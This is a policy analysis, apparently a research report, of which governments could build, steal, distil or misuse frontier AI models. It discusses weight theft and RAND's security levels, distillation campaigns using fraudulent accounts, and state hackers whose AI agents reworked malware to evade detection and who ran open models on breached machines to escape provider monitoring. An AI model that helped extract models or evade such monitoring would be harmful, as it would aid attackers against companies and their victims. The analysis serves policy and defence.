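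Other countries also have serious developers, including Mistral in France, LG and Naver in South Korea, Sberbank and Yandex in Russia, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some also build on other developers' models. K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university and the company G42 released in 2025, started from an open-weight model by Alibaba. Such a product shows that a country has competent engineers, but not that it could have trained the underlying model. Authorised chip sales to the Gulf may change what developers there can do.

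### The argument from decisive strategic advantage

China is therefore a clear second in the ability to build frontier AI. That alone doesn't justify neglecting the countries below it. The argument from decisive strategic advantage is supposed to. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set it out from its supporters' own writings. It has three steps:

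1. AI systems take over most AI research. Each improvement then speeds up the next, and the first developer to reach this point pulls away from everyone else.
2. The leading country turns its AI into military power, such as cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, or huge swarms of drones.
3. It uses that power, or threatens to, to shut down rival AI programmes, and so makes its lead permanent.

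Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience with his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted limits on the technology.

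Amodei calls his version, also from 2024, an "entente". A coalition of democracies would build up its AI quickly and deny rivals the chips they need. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would then have to either become democratic and gain access to AI's economic benefits or face a militarily superior coalition. His company, Anthropic, made a related case in 2026, calling for tighter limits on China's compute and on distillation so that democracies would hold a "commanding lead" by 2028. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

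The first step requires more than fast progress. If two countries improve at the same exponential rate, the one behind stays the same number of months behind. A lead becomes permanent only if better AI speeds up the leader's progress by more than the follower can make up by copying. The record since 2023 doesn't show this happening, as China's lag has never exceeded 14 months and is now about half that. But those few years can't refute the first step, because people still did much of the research and the step concerns a time when AI does most of it. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, even Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

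The American advantage in chips is largest now, and AI Futures Project accepts that a takeoff in the 2030s would favour China. The benefit of chip controls also depends on timing. ChinaTalk calculates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that Washington cuts off would delay Chinese frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, and that the new restrictions might delay it by about six months in total. On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, six months could determine the balance of power this century, but if progress stays roughly steady, China would only get each capability half a year later.

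The second step is weaker, because somebody has to design, test, manufacture and deploy the weapons, and China is very good at manufacturing. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would accept models one or two years behind the best and try to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. According to the post, this makes sense only if AI doesn't quickly become superhuman, because a head start in drones would then matter little. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Aschenbrenner argues that the advantage would be decisive even against them, but the attacker would have to disable nearly every missile and submarine on the first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the real enemy.

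The third step works only if the rival does not try to stop the leader. A government that believed the argument and was losing would have a strong motive to sabotage or attack the leader's programme while it still could, and Aschenbrenner himself mentions "last-ditch military attempts". The whole argument also works only if people can control the AI they build. If they can't, a country gains nothing by building it first.

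For anyone who accepts all three steps, the focus on China is clearly right, at least among foreign governments, because a state several years behind can't come first, however badly it might behave. Someone who thinks the steps are only possible should still give extra weight to the nearest rival, much as the possibility of a rare catastrophe changed the totals in the worked example. But that extra weight comes from a sequence of events that nobody has observed, and the same reasoning would apply to the American government if it came first.

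### Is Beijing trying to get there first?

Official Chinese plans contain little about AGI. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and see current methods as promising but probably inadequate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke look for the leadership's real priorities in a 2024 resolution on reform, which Xi Jinping helped to draft and which is about economic development and dependence on foreign technology.

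Other China specialists agree. Sheehan told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through economies and gave no country permanent control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He acknowledged that the military and security agencies also want AI.

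Past claims that the Chinese government has a secret crash programme to build AGI have been unreliable. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, takes a much darker view of China's plans. FDD's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) draws on the Chinese military's doctrine of "intelligentized warfare", in which AI would coordinate precision strikes on an enemy's command systems. The military is also putting AI into weapons, logistics, hospitals and training. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to turn private innovation to military use, and a 2017 law obliges companies to cooperate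 with the intelligence services. FDD's analysts say the policy and the law leave Chinese AI companies little independence from the state.

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. FDD makes a good case that China wants AI for military and economic power, but doesn't claim that Beijing is racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make a good case that it isn't, but say little about what China's army does with the AI it has. FDD's evidence is more relevant to judging China's willingness to misuse AI, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's is more relevant to the argument from decisive strategic advantage.

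Chinese companies are the best reason to think there may be a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective. They have much less to spend than their American rivals, but they want more chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for American permission to install 1.12 million H200s, a more powerful version of the H100, in their own data centres in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk reports that officials returned the applications without a decision.

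A shortage of chips could also explain Beijing's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strong industry and plentiful data. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't get the compute might well choose the same strategy. If scarcity is the reason, cheaper or more plentiful chips could change China's aims quite quickly, and its present plans would be a poor guide to its behaviour in 2030.

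### How more countries become able to build it

The lead in compute protects against new entrants only for a while, because developers keep finding better training methods and data, which reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Each new generation of chips also provides more compute for the same money.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. More actors can afford to reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and everyone, including the leaders, can do more with the compute they already have (the performance effect). The leaders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later. Pilz, Heim and Brown see that delay as a chance to prepare defences.

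A simple calculation gives an idea of how long the interval might be. Suppose a state has one hundredth of the compute that developers used to train today's best model. If training becomes g times as efficient every year, the state can match today's model after t years, where

gᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln g.

Estimates of g vary widely, so the table below uses several. In the middle column, the state's compute stays fixed. In the last column, it grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

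| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to match today's frontier, compute fixed | Years if compute also grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Many governments could afford one hundredth of the United States' AI computing power. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, one hundredth of its share is about 130,000. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, that would cost several billion dollars, not including buildings and power.

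The state would still be behind the leaders when it matched today's frontier. In the slowest case, with a threefold efficiency gain each year and a fixed stock of chips, reaching that point takes 4.2 years. If the leaders' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, they will by then have about 46 times as much as they do now, and they benefit from the same efficiency gains. The hundredfold gap in compute will have grown to more than 4,000-fold. This makes the state less of a threat than when it started if the danger lies in having the best AI, but being far behind the frontier is no reassurance if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen.

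The calculation leaves out several things that would slow the state down. It assumes that new training methods spread freely, although companies increasingly keep them secret, and that these methods work as well on a small budget as on a large one. The state also needs skilled staff, good training data, and enough compute left over to run the finished model. Efficiency gains could slow as well.

The biggest omission makes the times in the table too long, because the state could download a model instead of building one. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models in early 2026 were only about four months behind the best closed ones, which is much shorter than any of those times.

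## Which governments could steal or copy it

A government that wants a better model than the open-weight ones can try to steal the weights of a closed model, or copy some of its abilities through distillation. Both take far less compute than building a frontier model, so more governments could attempt them.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on theft, draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Once the thief can run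 the model, the developer can't enforce its restrictions or monitor what the thief does.

A stolen model doesn't improve, however, because the thief gets neither the staff who made it nor the next version. The advantage also shrinks as training takes less compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a state could match the stolen model two years later with an eighth of the compute. Theft would therefore give a state earlier access rather than a permanent place at the frontier, though two years' early use of a dangerous ability might be all it wanted.

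Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry mainly about the theft of know-how, the techniques and design choices that make AI systems better. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. China has enough compute to train large models and could use stolen know-how at once. A state with few chips would gain more from stolen weights, because it could run a finished model but not train one. Guarding weights may therefore do more against smaller states than one would expect from the debate about China.

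### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five grades according to the resources behind them, and defines a security level (SL) for each grade.

| Grade | Who could mount such an attack | Level that would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and hobbyists | SL1 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
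| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 |
| 5 | The most capable state institutions, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

The grades describe operations rather than countries. The most capable states can run more than 100 grade 4 operations a year, but even they rarely attempt grade 5. Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it, and each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification, since attackers differ in money, skill and access. Its experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals and amateurs can do, so the bottom two rows of the table are the least certain.

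Attackers other than states could also steal a model's weights. RAND lists 38 ways to steal them. The experts thought that only eight were feasible for state attackers but not for anyone weaker when the target company had only basic security.

Some AI companies have policies that set security goals according to the attackers a model must withstand, but these goals don't show how secure the companies are now. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most frontier developers had roughly completed SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker also said that no company states its level publicly. This is one outsider's estimate, but if it is about right, most of these companies could not reliably stop a routine operation by any country's intelligence agency, provided the agency was competent.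 SL5, the highest level, is still some way off. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, reports that the SL5 Task Force is working on prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

### Which governments are capable of it

RAND doesn't list the countries in its upper grades, but "many intelligence agencies across the world" means more than one or two. In its threat assessment, ODNI names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as cyber threats. The public figures on their strength are rough. RAND cites an FBI director who implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. It also cites an estimate, from a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings, that North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

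The US government is probably the most capable. Long (2017), who worked with the US military and intelligence agencies, calls them the world's most capable cyber actors. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a press report that RAND cites. Israel almost certainly belongs in the upper grades too. RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among the heavily protected targets that attackers have breached, and outside experts widely attribute the best-known attack on it to the United States and Israel. There is less evidence on India. Canada suspects India of spying on Canadian government networks, which suggests that India has a capable service but doesn't show which grade it belongs in.

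A ranking by capability would therefore put at least two governments that Washington does not treat as adversaries near the top, but they may have less reason to steal a model. A friendly government can often buy access to one, and could lose American chips and intelligence if it were caught stealing. The American government has other ways of getting what it wants from companies in the United States. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

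Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, gave Congress a reason to expect theft from China in particular. He argued that China wants to overtake the United States by 2030 but lacks enough capital, skilled people and chips, so it must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. But almost every other government has less of all three, so scarcity alone would make China one of the less likely thieves. The argument therefore also depends on China's ambition and its ability to exploit what it steals, and China does stand out in both.

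### What witnesses told the House Intelligence Committee

Former officials told an open House Intelligence Committee hearing on threats to the United States on 21 July 2026 that the intelligence agencies needed to put more resources into protecting AI companies from foreign spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". McMaster said the long fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's attempts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said private companies were now among the main targets of espionage, and criticised the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports to China.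 Seth Jones of CSIS said many American states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

According to Defense One, witnesses named only China as spying on AI laboratories. They named other countries as more general threats. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) reports that the chairman, Rick Crawford, said both China and Russia had exploited American weaknesses in counterintelligence. Jones's written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, described an "authoritarian axis" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and accused all but North Korea of various kinds of cyber operations or spying. China was the only one he accused of doing so to skip the slow and costly work of developing new technology.

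The witnesses were giving expert judgements, and Defense One reports no case of a foreign government stealing a frontier model's weights. The precedent it cites for Chinese theft is the theft of data on military aircraft. A better-documented AI case involves an insider. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* reports that a former CIA officer told senators about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company.

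The hearing and the known cases can't rule out attempts by other governments. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. At the hearing, Representative Elise Stefanik blamed September 11 partly on a "failure of imagination" and said the country could not risk another. But when the witnesses discussed AI laboratories, they spoke only about China, which was already Washington's main worry.

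### Copying by distillation

A developer distils a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers to many questions. The developer doesn't get the rival's weights, and the new model mostly doesn't gain abilities that the questions didn't cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that models built this way are also "unlikely to retain" the protections that American companies add against uses such as making biological weapons. That is plausible, because the developer has little reason to ask questions the rival's model would refuse, but Anthropic published no test of it.

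*US warns China stealing AI secrets* paraphrases David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as telling the House committee on China in June 2026 that distillation allowed expensive AI models to be "reproduced" cheaply. That wording makes distillation sound too much like theft of weights, because the copier still needs a model of its own to train, along with engineers and chips.

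Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations, all against Chinese companies. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from its model Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a later letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign using almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

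| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Claude's capabilities in general |

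DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies in the February announcement, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Alibaba's alleged campaign was about 1.7 times the size of the other three companies' campaigns combined, averaging 640,000 exchanges a day. These figures don't measure how much the companies' models improved. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it valued the newest abilities.

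Google, by contrast, reported in February that it had found more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* first links such copying to state-backed hackers, but later says it came from private companies and researchers around the world instead. Google named no company or country in ITPro's account. The White House and other large American AI companies have also accused Chinese firms of distillation, according to Defense One.

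Anthropic holds most of the evidence against the named companies. It says it identified the three laboratories with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. These details make the accusation specific, but the announcement contains no records that an outsider could check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing its AI* (2026) reported that Alibaba had already sued the Pentagon that week to get off a list of firms with alleged links to China's army.

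The Institute for Progress found that Chinese models trail by less than the gap in compute would predict. This is only indirect evidence of large-scale distillation, because better engineering or more smuggled chips than analysts have counted would also shorten the lag.

It's also unclear how unusual the conduct was. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models, and Fortune (2026) questioned where improper distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic alleges that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China. It does not accuse the Chinese government, though the government could benefit from what the companies learn.

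Smaller countries could afford to do the same. If exchanges averaged 1,500 words, 28.8 million of them would cost about $290,000 at the running cost RAND gave in 2024. Most governments could afford it even if the real price were fifty times higher. They could start from a free open-weight model, as the makers of K2 Think in Abu Dhabi did, so the main limits would be engineers and training chips.

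### Which defences also stop other governments

A company that prepares to protect its weights from China gives up little protection against anyone else, as long as it defends against every method the strongest attacker could use and not just those people associate with China. A company that reached SL5 would have put in place everything in SL1 to SL4, and could probably stop Russian, Israeli or Indian spies as well as criminals. But RAND cautions that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect a company from the others. A company that prepared only for hackers in China could still lose its weights to an employee with a grudge.

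The focus on China could also do harm by making the intermediate security levels look useless. Suppose, using invented numbers and assuming independent attempts, that a company at SL3 faces a 30% chance of theft by China in a given year and a 10% chance from each of ten less capable states. Moving to SL4 cuts these to 25% and 1%. Against China alone, the improvement is small, but the chance that at least one of the eleven states succeeds falls from 76% to 32%. Since SL5 is so far off, most of the benefit available in the next few years may come from stopping attackers other than China.

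Know-how is harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered leaks through people, including employees who talk too freely, highly feasible for all five grades of attacker. They mainly propose dividing up information so that few people know everything. This works against every country, but at the upper levels it also means vetting staff to government standards and restricting their travel and communication, possibly with help from the national security agencies.

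Screening staff by nationality is a much narrower measure. It addresses a real risk, since Jones describes Chinese intelligence services intimidating members of the diaspora, and a person with family in China may be easier to pressure. But it does nothing about a spy for another state, or about an American whom China recruits. Jones's latest example of Chinese espionage is John Rogers, a former senior adviser at the Federal Reserve, whom a check for Chinese nationality would not have caught. Screening could also deprive American companies of a lot of talent, because many of the world's top AI researchers come from China. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at the June hearing on Chinese espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Limiting how many people can reach the weights, and monitoring all of them, would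 cover spies of any nationality.

Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out that chip controls don't cover distillation at scale, although Anthropic argues that they still limit it because the copier needs advanced chips. Anthropic already refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it says Chinese laboratories got access anyway through intermediaries. Its newer defences are designed to detect large, coordinated and repetitive use, and they can flag a copier in any country. A ban on Chinese customers would not apply to most of the "researchers around the world" whom Google says it blocked.

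## What governments do with models that anyone can use

A government doesn't need to build or steal an AI model if it can open an account with an AI company or download an open-weight model. In LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at TrendAI, says that access to advanced models matters to state-backed hackers, not ownership of them. Nearly every government can get a model in one of these ways, so China's advantage in chips over Russia or Iran matters much less. The important differences between governments are how willing they are to do harm and how much damage they could do with the model's help. The best evidence for critics of the focus on China is that AI companies keep finding spies, hackers and propagandists from many countries among their users.

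### The record by country

Most of the evidence comes from reports that companies publish after closing accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group published editions of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in February, May, September and November. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* cover the last two.

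Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes a North Korean employment fraud, and its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese operation. A 2026 report, also titled *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, OpenAI publishes similar reports with less analysis of individual campaigns.

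Anthropic says it banned the accounts in all its 2026 cases, and Google disabled the accounts it reported in February, so the table lists other outcomes.

| Country | Source | Purpose | Scale and outcome | Basis for naming the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Anthropic, Nov 2025 | Espionage | About 30 targets, a handful of successful intrusions | Anthropic's judgement that a state sponsored the group |
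| China | Google Threat Intelligence Group, Feb 2026 | Research on individuals, separatist groups and weaknesses in American targets | At least four groups; no breakthrough in ability | Groups that Google already tracked |
| China | Help Net Security, Sept 2026 | Automated hacking systems | Two groups, one of which got no further than trying to build its system | Google's judgement that both have links to China |
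| China | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Material from over 100 WhatsApp groups | Work in Chinese; targets that match state security's priorities |
| Russia | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine and drone makers | More than 20 targets; hundreds of gigabytes stolen | A Russian-speaking operator; methods and targets that fit a known group |
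| Russia | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts | Links to an influence organisation under Russian intelligence |
| North Korea | Anthropic, Aug 2025; LBC | Getting remote jobs under false identities | More than 100 American employers in one scheme | For that scheme, a US Justice Department case |
| North Korea | Hindustan Times, Nov 2026 | Attacks on cryptocurrency platforms | Targets in the US and Europe | A suspected match with a group that Google tracks |
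| Iran | Google Threat Intelligence Group, Feb 2026 | Research on targets, deceptive messages, malicious software | One group; no breakthrough in ability | A known government-backed group |
| Iran | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Propaganda for three state institutions | Six languages, with plans for 20; posts on several platforms | Users named their own employers; public sources supported this |
| United Arab Emirates | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | About 300 fake accounts; effect on policy unconfirmed | High confidence; a planning file named senior officials as recipients |
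| Saudi Arabia | Google Threat Intelligence Group, Feb 2026 | Political propaganda | No breakthrough in ability | Google named the country but no institution |
| Mali | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | A system for intercepting phone communications | Designed to cover every mobile operator in the country | A consultant worked for the security authorities |

The Russian espionage campaign probably did the most damage. The hackers mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, officers and diplomats. Their second interest was military drones, and they stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. They also took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. People chose the targets, but AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of tasks by themselves,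 did much of the work. When security products began to recognise the group's malicious software, the agents altered it until the products no longer recognised it.

Microsoft reached a similar view of this group. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*, Microsoft reported in August 2026 that hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard had attacked hotel guests through the wifi, and that AI had done a significant part of the group's work. The US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic cites Microsoft's research, so the two companies' conclusions aren't fully independent, but few other cases have a second source.

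The Chinese campaign of 2025 mattered because so much of it was automated, but any head start Chinese hackers had in this use of AI was short. Less than a year after disclosing the campaign, Anthropic wrote that the same approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One attacker was a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics.

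North Korea's false job applicants show how a poor state can profit from a commercial chatbot. According to LBC, they used AI to disguise their faces, write their CVs and answer technical questions during live interviews. The jobs bring in money for the regime and give it access to employers' systems. In at least one case, workers reached sensitive information at a defence contractor developing AI-powered equipment. TrendAI's researchers say the applicants increasingly target AI companies, so the scheme could also be used to steal model weights or know-how. The workers got jobs at 100 or more American companies, though the researchers don't claim that AI helped with every job.

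Iran has reportedly used AI for propaganda and to prepare for hacking. During the 2026 war, one of three propaganda operations falsely attributed claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings. LBC reports that another group, which American authorities link to the Revolutionary Guards, asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment and about electricity grids and contractors in Jordan. By September, Google had seen Iranian hackers use AI to develop parts of their attack systems, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

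Which countries feature most depends on the kind of misuse. Anthropic described nine influence operations in September 2026. It traced two to Russian state bodies or state media, one to Iranian institutions, one to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and five to private companies, political operators and an exiled opposition movement. None came from China. But Chinese and Iranian state-aligned users are prominent in Anthropic's surveillance cases. One Chinese office that monitors religious groups was using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts.

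Beijing produces propaganda too. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists China among the countries whose propagandists used Gemini, and TrendAI describes a China-linked campaign that tried to turn Americans' worries about electricity bills into opposition to data centres.

The Emirati case complicates any division of governments into friends and adversaries, because the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a close American partner. The user ran a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and wrote testimony that did not mention the UAE for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

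### How much difference the AI made

The companies became more worried over the year. In February 2026, Google had seen no state-backed group gain abilities that "fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In May, it described a shift to using AI on an industrial scale. According to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*, the May findings included Chinese and North Korean interest in finding software flaws, along with pro-Russian propaganda that used cloned voices to impersonate journalists.

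Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that by November Google had found a system that discovered and exploited software flaws without human involvement. The press accounts don't connect the system to any government. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* mentions a comment in Russian in one of the system's files, which is a clue to who wrote it but not to who employed them.

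The effect of propaganda is easier to overestimate. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest real audiences came through state radio and television. AI let the small staff of the Russian operation in the Central African Republic produce more, but the operation reached people because it had a radio station.

### What the companies cannot see

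The table is good evidence that particular governments, or people working for them, have misused AI, but weak evidence of which government does so most. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and Martin points out that the company gives no overall figures on the misuse it detects. Elsewhere, Anthropic reports banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that total includes criminals and amateurs as well as states.

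Each company also sees mainly what happens on its own service. One of the Chinese groups described in Google's September edition could send its questions to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, so each of the three companies might have seen only part of the operation. Some attackers log in with stolen credentials, so their activity looks like the rightful owner's. Anthropic can see someone planning a propaganda campaign, but not what happens after the posts go out.

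Attribution is another weakness. Anthropic called the Chinese espionage group "state-sponsored" in November 2025, but called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored" in September 2026. In the Syrian case, it had only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. Some headlines are stronger than the evidence supports. Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) attributes all three activities to Russia, though the drone software came from developers linked to the Russian Academy of Sciences, according to Refresher's *Rusi zneužili AI model Claude*.

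A group in the Chinese city of Changsha is especially hard to classify. Its members targeted about fifty organisations and collected foreign military documents that a state would want. But two of them were undergraduates, one was applying for jobs at a security company, and they focused their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not say that the Chinese government directed it. AI lets students and activists carry out operations that once required a state's resources, so cases like this will become more common, and investigators can no longer treat sophistication as a sign that a government is responsible.

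The companies are also more likely to notice users from some countries than others. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so anyone there who gets access has already broken its rules and probably had to hide their location. An intelligence officer in India or Italy could open an ordinary account and look like any other customer. Tips from outside researchers can also skew which cases the companies find. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from researchers who specialise in tracking the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and there would be fewer tips about a country that no such specialists were watching.

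No Western government appears in the table. Western agencies may misuse these services less, hide it better, or use them under contracts that permit the same activity. American companies might also be reluctant to accuse their own government or its closest allies, since they depend on those governments for contracts and favourable regulation. This last explanation is plausible, but no company is known to have suppressed such a finding.

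There is also some evidence that AI companies are not generally reluctant to embarrass friendly countries. Google named Saudi Arabia, and Anthropic accused Emirati officials. Anthropic also identified an advertising agency in France, a technology company in Istanbul and a surveillance vendor that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean, although it did not establish that any of their governments was involved. If there is a blind spot, it probably concerns the United States and its closest intelligence partners more than other friendly countries.

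### Open-weight models and where they come from

The largest gap in the record is the use of open-weight models on people's own computers, where no company monitors it. Investigators usually learn about such use only when they examine a victim's computers or find an attacker's server.

Researchers have found a few examples. Ynet reports that a Chinese espionage group known as UNC6508 ran open models on the computers of institutions it had broken into, which gave it free computing power and let it avoid the monitoring on commercial services. SecurityWeek reports that the group's wider campaign spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America for several years. In another case, a hacker whom researchers could not identify switched from an American AI service to a Chinese one during a break-in, after the American service stopped working reliably.

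Running a good model still takes expensive hardware, and Google calls the cost of computing power and premium accounts one of the main barriers for attackers. Governments can pay that cost. Criminals steal access by using other people's accounts, and NTN24 reports that in some cases they ran up more than $100,000 of AI charges on a victim's account in one day.

How much help an open-weight model gives a hacker depends on how far it trails closed models. Daniel Remler of CNAS (2026, in *Red Lines*) reviewed the Chinese models available in the first half of 2026, most of them open-weight. On one widely used set of hacking exercises, several could do simple tasks but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5, by then almost a year old, could complete harder tasks alone.

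A government using those Chinese models would therefore probably have got less help than the Russian hackers got from Claude. This gap may not last long. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most powerful models, so an open-weight model could match the one the Russians used while still well behind the frontier.

Remler distinguishes two ways Chinese AI could threaten the United States. One is the Chinese state's own use of it. China's army is buying systems built on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and a university that works closely with the army has filed patents for using DeepSeek in decisions about drone swarms. The other is the spread of Chinese models around the world. Remler worries partly that foreign companies and governments will come to depend on Chinese technology. He also warns that hackers from Russia, Iran and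 North Korea, as well as criminals and terrorists, stand to benefit from models that anyone can download.

In that last case, someone else does harm with a model from China. Supporters of the focus on China can argue that this is a second reason for it, because if chip controls slow down the Chinese companies that publish strong models, they also slow down everyone who relies on those models. Chinese developers may also be less careful. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

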